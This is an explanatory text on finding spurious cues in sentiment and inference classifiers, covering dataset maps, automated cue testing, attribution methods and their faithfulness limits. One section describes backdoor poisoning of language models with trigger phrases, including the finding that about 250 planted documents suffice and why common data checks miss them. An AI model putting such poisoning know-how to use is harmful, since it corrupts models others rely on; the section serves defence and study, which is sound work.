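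The researchers also used the maps to choose training data. A RoBERTa model trained on only the most ambiguous third of SNLI scored 92.2% on the ordinary test, about the same as with all the data (92.0%). On a test from another source, it scored 63.5% instead of 61.8%. Gardner and colleagues found fewer imbalanced words in this kind of subset. But when trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, the model did no better than guessing until the researchers replaced a tenth of those examples with easy ones.

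"Dataset Cartography" maps four datasets, none of which contains reviews, so how well its regions separate good labels from bad ones in IMDb is unknown. Developers usually fine-tune a model such as BERT for only a few epochs, which leaves few probabilities to average. They can record the probabilities more often, after a set number of training steps.

Reading only the hard region of a map is a poor way to find spurious cues. A favourable review that ends in "8/10" may be easy because the model has learned to use the rating, and on the map it looks the same as a review that is easy because its praise is plain. Reviews on which a common cue misleads the model are more likely to be in the hard or ambiguous regions, mixed with mislabelled reviews. To separate the two, someone has to read each review and decide whether the text supports its label. If it does, the next step is to look for the cue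 that suggested the opposite label, such as Spielberg's name in a complaint.

### Testing whether the classifier relies on a cue

All of these checks give the developer a list of suspected cues. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both the search for cues and the test of whether a trained classifier relies on them. Its procedure has four main steps.

**A language model proposes cues.** GPT-4o reads the training texts in batches of 40, without their labels, and suggests up to five superficial patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful". A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each rule matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites those that don't. The program then merges rules that resemble each other and apply to similar sets of texts.

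**Statistical tests filter the rules.** The program runs every rule on 5,000 texts and uses 70% of the texts to test whether the rule is associated with each label. It keeps rules that pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% and have an odds ratio of at least 1.5, then repeats the test on the other 30%. It ranks the rules that pass both rounds by a score that weights odds ratio, coverage and precision equally, and keeps the top ten.

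**A screening program checks for errors that suggest a classifier relies on a particular rule.** If the rule is associated with positive labels, the program examines negative texts to which it applies. A classifier that relies on the rule should label these texts positive unusually often. A high error rate alone doesn't establish reliance, because the texts may differ from other negative texts in other ways.

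GPT-4o removes the cue by rewriting texts so that the rule no longer applies but the correct label stays the same. The code confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B checks the label. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier relies on the cue if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

On MNLI, which has the same task as SNLI but more varied texts, the test detected reliance on nine of the ten cues in BERT and six in RoBERTa. One cue BERT relied on was the presence of negation words in the second sentence, which is associated with contradiction. Removing these words lowered the probability BERT gave to contradiction by 7.9 points. The test did not detect reliance on the cue with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, in either model. That cue is the presence of words such as "always" in the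 first sentence and "never" in the second, and the researchers had only 27 usable edits for it, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

On sentiment, the filters and the edits gave opposite answers.

| Dataset | Cues that passed the filters | Mean odds ratio | Cues with enough texts to test | Cues BERT relied on | Mean change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 10 | 4.94 | 5 | 0 | 0.26 points |
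| IMDb | 10 | 5.14 | 8 | 0 | 0.67 points |

All twenty cues looked strong statistically, and on average more than 80% of the texts that contained one had the associated label. But almost all of them consist of opinion words. The IMDb list includes "stupid", "worst", "superb" and "amazing", which are genuine cues under the causal definition. One rule was meant to find "favorite" near a negation, but its code counts the letters "no" anywhere in the text as a negation, even in "know" or "another", so it effectively just searches for "favorite" and "favorites".

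None of the ten IMDb rules concerns a typed rating such as "8/10", though a line of code can easily find one. High and low scores would need separate rules, because a rule for any score out of ten would match both praise and complaints. Either GPT-4o didn't propose such rules, or they didn't reach the top ten, perhaps because too few reviews contain a score. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether BERT relies on typed ratings. Other researchers have tested this by examining explanations of a model's predictions.

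Ravuru and Srivastava read the result as confirmation that the edits filter out words that merely correlate with the label. They also say BERT has learned to ignore these correlations, which overstates the result. Every edit had to keep the review's opinion, so after GPT-4o removed "superb", the rest of the text still expressed praise. The small changes show only that BERT doesn't need any one of these words when a review contains other evidence. It may still use them, as a good sentiment classifier should.

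The 3-point cutoff can also miss a cue that matters in other reviews. In a logistic regression, removing a word with a weight of 0.8 from a review with a score (log-odds) of 4 lowers the probability from 98.2% to 96.1%, a drop of 2.1 points. Removing the same word from a review with a score of 0.8 lowers the probability from 69% to 50%. IMDb reviews average about 230 words and usually contain plenty of evidence, so many of BERT's predictions are probably close to 0 or 1. Measuring the change in score instead of probability, or testing reviews with little other evidence, would be more sensitive.

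The sentiment experiment used one BERT model trained with one random seed, so it can't show whether another run would have relied on different cues. The quality of its edits is also uncertain. A human check found that 94 of 100 edits kept the correct label, but it covered only MNLI and a dataset of toxic comments. The search is also limited to cues that a rule can express, such as a text's length. It can't find cues such as a reviewer's style or a topic that many different words can indicate.

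The finding of no reliance on sentiment thus applies to thirteen sets of opinion words. It is little evidence about "Spielberg" or "horror", which weren't on the lists. It shows why a developer shouldn't try to remove a cue just because its odds ratio is high. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT's final layer to depend less on the eight IMDb cues, its accuracy fell from 92.1% to 91.9% on IMDb and from 79.0% to 75.3% on tweets, but rose by about a percentage point on SST-2.

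### Rare planted examples

The cues described so far arose by accident. An attacker can also poison the training data, adding examples that make a model behave differently when a particular phrase, called a trigger, appears. Because the model behaves normally without the trigger, ordinary tests don't reveal the change.

Earlier studies of large language models assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of planted documents mattered much more than their share. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more data. At every size, 250 documents were enough to make the model respond to the trigger,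 but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

When the researchers fine-tuned existing models, they again found that adding more clean examples made little difference to how well a given number of planted ones worked. Further training one model on clean data alone did weaken the planted examples' effect, to varying degrees.

These experiments used models that generate text, so 250 isn't an estimate for a review classifier. But for classifiers too, a large collection of honest reviews probably offers little protection by itself.

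Counting how often each word appears with each label reveals some planted examples. If a word occurs in n reviews that all have the same label, its z-statistic is √n, so 250 such reviews would give 15.8, which is easy to spot. Ten would give only 3.2, which may not stand out in a large vocabulary. Among 10,000 words that are unrelated to sentiment and each occur in ten reviews, about ten would appear only in positive reviews by chance, and another ten only in negative ones. Counting single words may also miss a trigger that consists of several words.

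The other checks can also miss planted reviews. If 25 of 25,000 reviews are planted, a random sample of 200 has an 18% chance of including at least one. Confident learning looks for labels that a classifier would not have predicted. Once a classifier has learned the trigger from some of the planted reviews, it predicts the planted label for the rest, so the method would not flag them. On a map of the dataset, they would move towards the easy region, which is usually the largest and the least likely to be read. If anyone can submit reviews to the source, a developer therefore also needs a record of who submitted each one and when, since a burst from a few new accounts can look suspicious even when the text doesn't.

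## What can explanations of a model's predictions reveal?

Checks on the training data show which cues a classifier could use, while explanation methods trace a trained classifier's predictions back to words in the review or to particular training reviews. Several research groups have tried these methods on the same cue, the ratings that some IMDb reviewers type into their text. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) found phrases such as "3 out of 10" in at least 12% of reviews, spread evenly over both labels and both halves of the data, so the training data contains thousands of them.

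A hypothetical logistic regression shows how the methods work. It has a bias of 0.2 and treats a rating as a single word. Its weights are +1.5 for "great", −2.0 for "4/10", +2.0 for "9/10" and zero for all other words.

| Text | Score | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|
| Great cast, 4/10 | 0.2 + 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.3 | 43% |
| Great cast | 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7 | 85% |
| Great cast, 9/10 | 0.2 + 1.5 + 2.0 = 3.7 | 98% |
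| Cast, 4/10 | 0.2 − 2.0 = −1.8 | 14% |
| Cast | 0.2 | 55% |

BERT has about 109 million weights, and none of them belongs to a particular rating, so a developer cannot see a rating's influence by reading the weights and has to find it indirectly.

### Which words account for a prediction?

Feature attribution gives each word of a review a score for its contribution to the prediction. The simplest way is to delete the word and run the model again. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, measured how much the loss on the correct label changes:

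importance = (loss without the word − loss with it) / loss with it

If the correct label for "Great cast, 4/10" is negative, the model's loss is 0.55. Deleting the rating raises the loss to 1.87, an importance of 2.4, while deleting "great" lowers it to 0.15, an importance of −0.7. A negative importance means the model does better without the word. Li and colleagues used such scores to find words that confused a neural network trained on film sentences. One was "skip" in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", with an importance of −0.83. (Their printed formula has the two losses in the opposite order, but the scores they report have the signs used here.)

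Deleting one word at a time can understate a cue, as can GPT-4o's removal of "superb" from reviews that still expressed praise. Li and colleagues therefore also trained a program to look for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. In the invented review, that set contains only "4/10".

LIME, a method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deletes words in many combinations:

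1. Make several thousand copies of the review, each with a random selection of words removed.
2. Record the probability that the model gives to each copy.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts these probabilities from the words still present, using no more than a chosen number of words.

The fit minimises the sum, over all copies, of

closeness × (model's probability − linear model's prediction)²

where closeness is exp(−distance²/σ²), so copies that resemble the original count for more, and σ sets how quickly the others lose weight. The weights of the fitted model are the explanation. In the invented example there are only four combinations of "great" and "4/10" to consider. If they count equally, the fit gives "great" +29 percentage points and the rating −41.

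"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, applies the method to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out messages, but the explanation of one prediction ranked words from the message header, such as "Posting", among the most influential. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Such an explanation can reveal a problem that the developer hadn't suspected. LIME approximates the classifier's behaviour around each prediction with a linear model, which may fit badly if words interact, for example if the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" precedes it.

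A gradient is cheaper to compute than thousands of deletions. It is the slope of the model's output with respect to each input, in other words how fast the output would change if the input changed slightly. For logistic regression, the slope of the probability p with respect to a word's count is

weight × p × (1 − p)

This gives −2.0 × 0.43 × 0.57 = −0.49 for "4/10" in "Great cast, 4/10", but only about +0.05 for "9/10" in "Great cast, 9/10". The two ratings have equally large weights, but the slope is ten times smaller in the favourable review because the probability is already near 100% there and has little room to rise. In a neural network, each word enters as a list of numbers and so has a list of slopes, which researchers reduce to one score, for example by averaging them or by taking the length of the list as a vector. The length is never negative, so it doesn't show which label the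 word made more likely.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to deal with flat regions of this kind. They start from a baseline that carries no information, such as a text whose word vectors are all zero. They then move in a straight line to the real input and average the slopes along the way:

attribution of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

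Here x is the input, x′ the baseline and F the model's output. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the line are enough to approximate the integral. The attributions always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. The invented model gives 55% with no words and 43% for "Great cast, 4/10". Integrated gradients splits the −12.4-point difference into +37.3 for "great" and −49.7 for the rating.

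The table compares the four methods on two reviews, in percentage points of probability. Gradients are multiplied by the word's count, which is one.

| Method | "great" with "4/10" | "4/10" | "great" with "9/10" | "9/10" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | +28.4 | −42.0 | +7.6 | +13.0 |
| LIME, equal closeness | +29.0 | −41.4 | +18.6 | +24.0 |
| Gradient | +36.7 | −48.9 | +3.5 | +4.7 |
| Integrated gradients | +37.3 | −49.7 | +18.3 | +24.3 |

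All the methods rank the rating "9/10" above "great", but their figures for the rating's contribution differ by a factor of five. Deletion measures the practical effect of one particular change to the text. The other figures depend more on the analyst's choices, such as the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly notes that the theorems singling out integrated gradients fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

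### How much does BERT rely on typed ratings?

In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT on 5,000 IMDb reviews and tested it on 100 others that each contained a rating. Before looking at any explanations, they changed the ratings to see whether the predicted label changed.

| Change to the rating | Predictions that flipped |
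|---|---|
| Delete it | 9% |
| Subtract it from 10, so that 1 becomes 9 | 34% |
| Replace it with 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones | 38% |

BERT clearly relies on the ratings, but deleting them left 91 of the 100 predictions unchanged, so the rest of the text was usually enough for the same label. The sample is small, and the true share of labels that change after deletion could be anywhere from about 5% to 16%. The tests that changed more labels used reviews whose prose and rating contradict each other. A changed label isn't clearly a mistake in those reviews, because a human reader might not know which to believe either. Deletion is the more relevant test for a developer who wants to classify texts without scores.

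If these 100 reviews are typical of the 12% that contain a rating, deleting every rating in the collection would change about 1% of all predictions, and replacing each with the opposite extreme would change about 5%.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues then checked whether feature attribution would have drawn attention to the cue. They listed the five highest-scoring words in each of the 100 reviews. The list included a number from 1 to 10 for 64% of reviews when gradients were used to score the words and 78% when integrated gradients were used, compared with 1.7% when words were picked at random. Removing the rating seldom changed the label, however, so a high attribution score does not by itself mean that the prediction depends on the word.

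These detection rates are also higher than a developer could expect in practice, because the researchers tested only reviews that contained the cue. In 100 randomly chosen reviews, about 12 would have a rating. If integrated gradients put the rating in the top five as often as in the test, a number would appear on about nine of the 100 lists. Someone reading the lists might not notice this unless they already suspected ratings.

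### Which training reviews account for it?

Feature attribution shows that "4/10" lowered a score, but not where the model learned to treat it that way. Training-data attribution looks for the training reviews responsible. The obvious approach is to remove one review, train the model again and see how the prediction changes, but a developer can't do that for 25,000 reviews. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the result without retraining:

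change in test loss after removal ≈ (1/n) × g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_train

Here n is the number of training reviews, and g_test and g_train are the slopes of the loss on the test review and the training review with respect to the model's weights. H describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying by the inverse of H reduces a review's estimated influence when many other reviews constrain the same weights. The estimate assumes that training has found the only set of weights with the lowest possible loss, which is true of a regularised logistic regression but not of BERT.

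Analysts often set g_test for the label the model predicted. A positive value then means the model would be less confident without the training review, and a negative value means it would be more confident, as *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) explains.

Leaving out H and the factor 1/n makes the calculation simple enough to do by hand. For logistic regression, ignoring the bias, the product of the two slopes is the error on the test review times the error on the training review times the number of words the two reviews share. The invented model labels "Great cast, 4/10" negative with an error of 0.43. The table gives the scores for three training reviews.

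| Training review | Label | Error | Shared word | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat script, 4/10 | Negative | 0.14 | 4/10 | +0.06 |
| Great fun | Positive | −0.15 | great | −0.07 |
| Ignore the critics' 4/10 | Positive | −0.86 | 4/10 | −0.37 |

The typical complaint with a low rating supports the negative label. But the strangest review has by far the largest score, because the model gets it badly wrong. *RelatIF* (2020) reports a similar pattern with real data, where influence functions tend to return training examples that are atypical or misclassified and otherwise unrelated to the test example. Those examples may be useful to a developer looking for wrong labels. Dividing out the size of the slopes is better for finding ordinary reviews from which the model learned a cue. In the example, the score then depends only on the direction of the error and the words that the reviews share.

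An even cheaper method skips the loss altogether. It compares the vectors that the fine-tuned model computes for two reviews just before the final layer, and scores a training review by

similarity = −‖f_test − f_train‖²

A training review that is similar to the one being classified did not necessarily influence the prediction. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested this on BERT and the film sentences in SST-2 by removing the highest-scoring training examples and retraining. Removing 500 examples lowered the probability of the originally predicted label by 0.54 on average, whether they were chosen by similarity or by influence with normalised slopes. Removing 500 random examples lowered it by 0.02. Removing only the 50 most similar examples had no more effect than removing 50 random ones. Similarity therefore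 seems to find a relevant group, but it may not identify the most influential examples within it.

For one test sentence, influence functions over the top five layers of BERT took about five minutes on a graphics card from 2015. Restricting them to the last layer cut this to under 0.01 seconds, and computing similarity took under 0.0001 seconds.

All of these methods return whole reviews, so the developer has to work out which common property matters. For example, ten returned complaints might all end in a low rating but also share a language, a topic and a tone.

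### Words within influential reviews

Koh and Liang noted that one can also calculate how changing a word in a training review would affect a test prediction. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour and colleagues developed this into a way to find cues. For each test review, they took the 10% of training reviews with the highest influence or similarity scores and the 10% with the lowest. They found the word in each of these training reviews that contributed most to its score, and listed the five words that came up most often. In another version, they trained a small word-count model to tell the highest-scoring reviews from the lowest-scoring ones and listed the words with the largest weights.

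The table shows the percentage of the 100 test reviews whose five-word list included a number from 1 to 10. The last two rows combine training-data attribution with a method for scoring words.

| Source of the words | Gradients | Integrated gradients | Word-count model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test review itself | 64 | 78 | – |
| Training reviews, by similarity | 84 | 53 | 99 |
| Training reviews, by normalised influence | 98 | 78 | 48 |

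Three of the six combinations did better than integrated gradients applied only to the test review, one did equally well and two did worse. The 99% is the best of several attempts on 100 reviews. The table gives no reason to expect that combining methods helps in general, and a developer who didn't already know the answer couldn't have predicted which combination would work. Influence without word scores got 0%, because it treated every word of a retrieved review as equally important.

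Pezeshkpour and colleagues also report scores for two methods that rank words by their association with the label. Pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would by chance, scored 20%. The z-statistic of Gardner and colleagues scored 0%. These scores aren't directly comparable with those for attribution, so they don't show that the two methods work much worse. Each method produces one list of words for the whole training set, so the 20% means that one of the top five words was a number. The attribution scores were calculated over test reviews, all chosen because they contained a rating. One number among the five words most associated with a label might be enough to alert a developer. The z-statistic also ranked ratings among its top ten words, just below the top-five cutoff.

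The researchers then gave the methods to nine graduate students who had worked with similar models. The researchers had planted cues in the IMDb training reviews, such as the adjectives "cinematic" and "bizarre" in positive ones, or common first names. These cues no longer predicted the label in the test reviews. Each student saw ten misclassified reviews per method and tried to name the cue. The students could also enter their own texts to see the model's predictions.

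| Explanation shown | Cues identified | Texts tried | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential reviews with important words highlighted | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

The students mostly gave up early when they saw only whole training reviews. That result is probably reliable because the gap is so wide. The difference between 31.6% and 47.0% is much less certain, because there were only nine participants, all from the researchers' own institutions, and they spent longer on the combined method. Even with the best explanations, the students missed more than half of the cues. They had also been told to look for words that correlated with the sentiment of the training reviews, which a developer investigating an unexplained error wouldn't know to do.

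### The smallest edit that changes the label

Attribution scores give little information about what a review would have to contain to get the other label. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters use a two-stage method to search for a small, fluent edit that changes the prediction.

The editor is T5, a language model that can fill gaps in a text. To train it, the researchers take a training review, blank out the 20% to 55% of words with the largest gradients, and put the review's label in front. T5 learns to fill the gaps with words that suit the label.

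To search for an edit that changes the classifier's label, the program blanks out part of a new review, puts the opposite label in front and has the editor fill the gaps. It tries four amounts of blanking, generates 15 candidates for each and keeps the three that move the classifier furthest towards the opposite label. It stops when the label changes, and otherwise repeats these steps for up to three rounds.

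The editing program was tested on a RoBERTa classifier with a test accuracy of 95.9%. It flipped the classifier's prediction for each of 5,000 test reviews, changing 18.5% of the words on average. An edit takes about 15 seconds for an average IMDb review.

In one edit, a reviewer praises a war film's characters and acting and ends with "7/10". Changing the score to "4/10" was enough to make the classifier label the review negative. To see whether such cases were common, the researchers took the 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review's words. They divided each word's share of all removals by its share of all words in the original reviews, and did the same for insertions. The table lists the five words with the highest ratios in each group.

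| New label | Removed | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4/10, ridiculous, horrible, 4, predictable | excellent, enjoy, amazing, entertaining, 10 |
| Negative | 10/10, 8/10, 7/10, 9, enjoyable | awful, disappointed, 1, 4, annoying |

Nine of the twenty entries are ratings or numbers. To make a review negative, the program removed high ratings more disproportionately than any word of praise. This is good evidence that a model with 95.9% accuracy responded strongly to ratings. The researchers did not choose the reviews because they contained ratings.

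However, the table can't show how often the ratings decide the label. Keeping edits small favours short cues such as ratings. An edit within the 5% limit can also change up to eleven words in a 230-word review, so the rating may not have flipped the label alone. The editor learned from the same IMDb reviews that low ratings go with negative labels, so it would tend to insert them wherever they fit a gap. The deletion test on BERT is also evidence against the researchers' suggestion that a classifier may ignore the rest of a review that contains a rating.

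People choose different edits from the program's. In 76 reviews that experts had also rewritten to reverse the opinion, the program changed only about 30% of the words that the experts had changed. Crowd workers sometimes altered ratings too, but they were trying to change the correct label, whereas the program only has to change the model's prediction.

Contrastive edits have one clear advantage over attribution scores: they can add words. In the invented model, "Great cast" has an 85% probability of being positive. Scores for "great" and "cast" can't show how a rating would affect the prediction, but adding "4/10" lowers the probability to 43%. The researchers tested this ability with a reading-comprehension model. In 10% of its training examples, they put the phrase "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence containing the correct answer. The model's accuracy was 84%, the same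 as without the planted phrase, so the test score didn't expose the problem. But the phrase appeared in 17.2% of the edits that changed the model's answers, often enough for a reader to notice.

### Grouping many explanations

Reading explanations one at a time is slow, and a few striking cases can mislead. Ebert and colleagues instead sorted thousands of them automatically. They used a BERT model with 93% accuracy on IMDb and drew 2,500 test reviews that it had labelled negative. The procedure was as follows:

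1. Score every word of each review by the length of its gradient vector.
2. Represent the review as a list with one entry for every item in BERT's vocabulary. Enter the scores of the five highest-scoring words and set the rest to zero.
3. Scale all the lists to the same length.
4. Divide the reviews into five groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts similar lists together.

For the review "Great cast, 4/10", the largest entries in an explanation of the prediction might be those for "4", "10" and "great". The explanation for a review of a different film that also gave 4/10 would have similar entries, even if the two reviews had little else in common.

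In four of the groups, the highest-scoring words were ordinary terms of criticism, such as "worst" and "boring". In the remaining group, which contained 5% of the reviews, they were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". Ebert and colleagues had searched the reviews for ratings and found them in 245. This group contained half of those 245 reviews, and 98% of the reviews in the group had a rating. They found the same pattern among reviews labelled positive, where the ratings were from 7 to 10.

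Unlike the 100 test reviews in the BERT experiment, these reviews had not been selected for their ratings, and reviews with ratings made up less than a tenth of the sample. The result is closer to what a developer would see when looking for unknown cues. The test wasn't blind, because the researchers knew from earlier work that IMDb models respond to ratings. But a group described by five digits and symbols would probably attract attention even without that knowledge.

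Grouping the reviews by their text alone worked much less well. When the researchers weighted words by their association with the predicted label, the best group was only 12% rated reviews, compared with 10% in the whole sample. One reason is that digits such as "3" occur in both positive and negative reviews. Grouping by BERT's own summary vector also gave 12%. Using twenty groups instead of five changed the gradient-based groups little. With the summary vector, it produced a group that was 94% rated reviews, but that group contained only a fifth of all the rated reviews.

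The choice of attribution method mattered just as much. With integrated gradients, only 13% of the reviews in the best group contained a rating, although in the experiment by Pezeshkpour and colleagues the same method had ranked a number among the top five words more often than gradients did. The two tests measure different things, since a rating can be among a review's five highest-scoring words and still have too small a score to determine which group the review joins. The experiments also used different models and different ways of turning a list of slopes into one score. Neither result is enough to choose a method for another dataset.

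Most of the rated reviews outside the group had at most one digit among their five highest-scoring words. The model may have relied less on the rating in those reviews, or the gradients may have understated the rating's effect, as they do for "9/10" in the invented example. Testing this would require changing the ratings in both sets of reviews and comparing how often the predicted label flips.

The same approach also found a cue that few people would have thought to look for. A model had sorted comments by Wikipedia editors into toxic and non-toxic, and one tight group consisted of automatically generated messages that began with "redirect talk:". These messages made up more than 1% of the test set, and the model apparently treated the opening words as a strong sign that a comment was harmless. The messages were easy to recognise because the cue was a fixed phrase. The lists that Ebert and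 colleagues used don't record word order or position, so grouping them would not reveal a classifier that relied on a review's last sentence or its length.

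## How far can those explanations be trusted?

Attribution methods can give conflicting rankings to the same word in the same text. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used four methods to explain one prediction by a BERT model trained on SST-2. The length of the gradient ranked the word "eastwood" highest in the sentence, LIME and another method ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients ranked it in between. Part of the conflict may arise because the gradient's length ignores sign, so a word that counts strongly against the predicted label can rank first by that measure and last by one that includes sign. A developer who suspected that the model relied on famous names still wouldn't know whether this example supported the suspicion.

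### Convincing and accurate explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did. An explanation that highlights "dull" in a complaint is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model responded mainly to the "3/10" at the end. A faithful explanation may also look absurd if the model is bad.

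They argue that people shouldn't judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who could do so would already understand the model. They also argue that an explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful. Suppose a program highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model only when content words were highlighted, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights contained no information about which words the model used.

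Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every explanation to be unfaithful for some inputs, because it simplifies the model. They recommend asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of texts. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

### Deleting the highlighted words

Researchers often estimate the faithfulness of highlights with two measures, where p is the probability of the label that the model predicted for the full text:

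comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlighted words alone)

Good highlights have high comprehensiveness, because the prediction weakens without them, and low sufficiency, because they support the prediction by themselves. The invented model from the previous section labels "Great cast, 4/10" negative with a probability of 57.4%. If an explanation highlights "4/10", deleting the rating lowers that probability to 15.4%, so comprehensiveness is 42.0 points. Keeping only the rating raises it to 85.8%, so sufficiency is −28.4 points. If the explanation highlighted "great" instead, the two figures would swap.

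Both measures are flawed because deleting words creates texts unlike those in the training data. The model's output may then change because the text is strange, not because the deleted words mattered. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) studies the systematic part of this effect, known as missingness bias. In one of its examples, a model finds a tumour in a brain scan but changes its answer to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out, although the tumour is still visible.

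They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each label before and after random deletions:

bias = sum over labels of (share after) × log(share after / share before)

If a classifier labels 50% of intact reviews positive but 80% after deletions, the bias is 0.8 × log(1.6) + 0.2 × log(0.4), or about 0.19. The bias is zero if the percentages stay the same.

Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and replace its output scores z with Wz + b. They choose W and b so that the corrected prediction for a text with deleted words matches the model's original prediction for the intact text. With two labels, this requires fitting only six numbers. They recommend a separate correction for each share of deleted words. The method reduced the bias on medical images, exam questions and patient data, but they did not test it on sentiment.

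The correction can undo a general drift towards one label, but it uses only the output scores, so it can't recover what a particular word contributed. For a classifier with a single score, such as logistic regression, it stretches and shifts that score, so ranking words by the effect of deleting each one gives the same order as before. LIME's explanation can change, because LIME combines copies of the review with different numbers of words deleted.

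Developers also can't assume that a classifier's faithfulness score still holds after retraining, even if its accuracy hasn't changed. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added a penalty to the training of a BERT model for court cases, hoping to make it fairer. The model's fairness and classification performance didn't change, but the sufficiency of its explanations got worse with all five random seeds. A penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect.

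### What one score per word leaves out

Even a perfect deletion test can't make a list of word scores describe how words combine. Suppose a model gives these scores:

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "good" | +2 |
| "not" | 0 |
| "not good" | −2 |

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides a score among words by adding them in every possible order and averaging the change that each word makes. "Good" adds 2 when it comes first and subtracts 2 when it follows "not", so its value is 0. "Not" adds nothing when it comes first and subtracts 4 when it joins "good", so its value is −2. The two values add up to −2, the score of "not good", as they should.

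The zero for "good" is an average of two opposite effects. Deleting the word moves the score from −2 to 0, so a developer who took the zero to mean that "good" is irrelevant would be wrong.

Deletion gives −2 for "good" and −4 for "not", which add up to −6, although the two words together change the score by only −2. When it weights all four combinations equally, LIME gives 0 for "good" and −2 for "not", the same as the Shapley values, but its linear model is off by 1 on all four scores. A full description takes three numbers: +2 for "good", 0 for "not" and an extra −4 when both appear.

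A second model could give any text containing "not" a score of −2 and ignore "good". Its Shapley values for "not good" would also be 0 for "good" and −2 for "not". Deleting "good" changes the first model's output but not the second's, yet a developer who saw only the Shapley values couldn't tell the models apart.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular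 method based on Shapley values.

Even when a classifier uses only one feature, a complete method's attribution may not show how changing that feature would affect the score. Suppose a classifier scores reviews only by their number of exclamation marks, giving 0 to a review with none and +2 to a review with five. With the empty review as the baseline, any complete method must attribute +2 to the five marks, whether a sixth would raise the score or lower it.

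The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output behaves when one feature changes within a certain range, and who has only the attribution scores to go on. It makes two assumptions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

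Under these assumptions, for any attribution score and any behaviour near the input, some possible model has both. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the input and still get the same score. Bilodeau and colleagues express the result in terms of a test for whether a model relies on a feature:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No test based only on the scores can guarantee a better trade-off between sensitivity and specificity than guessing. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting reliance when it exists, and specificity is the chance of finding none when there is none. Both are calculated for the worst case among all possible models. A coin toss gives 50% for each, and always answering "yes" gives 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity.

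To test how often the methods fail on models that people actually train, rather than in the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

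The experiments didn't include text, and the theorem applies only partly to it. The theorem covers gradual changes to a word's vector, but not whether a word is present or absent in a review, because the proof needs inputs that can take more than a few values. The "not good" example shows that the same confusion can occur with words, but it doesn't show how common this is in BERT.

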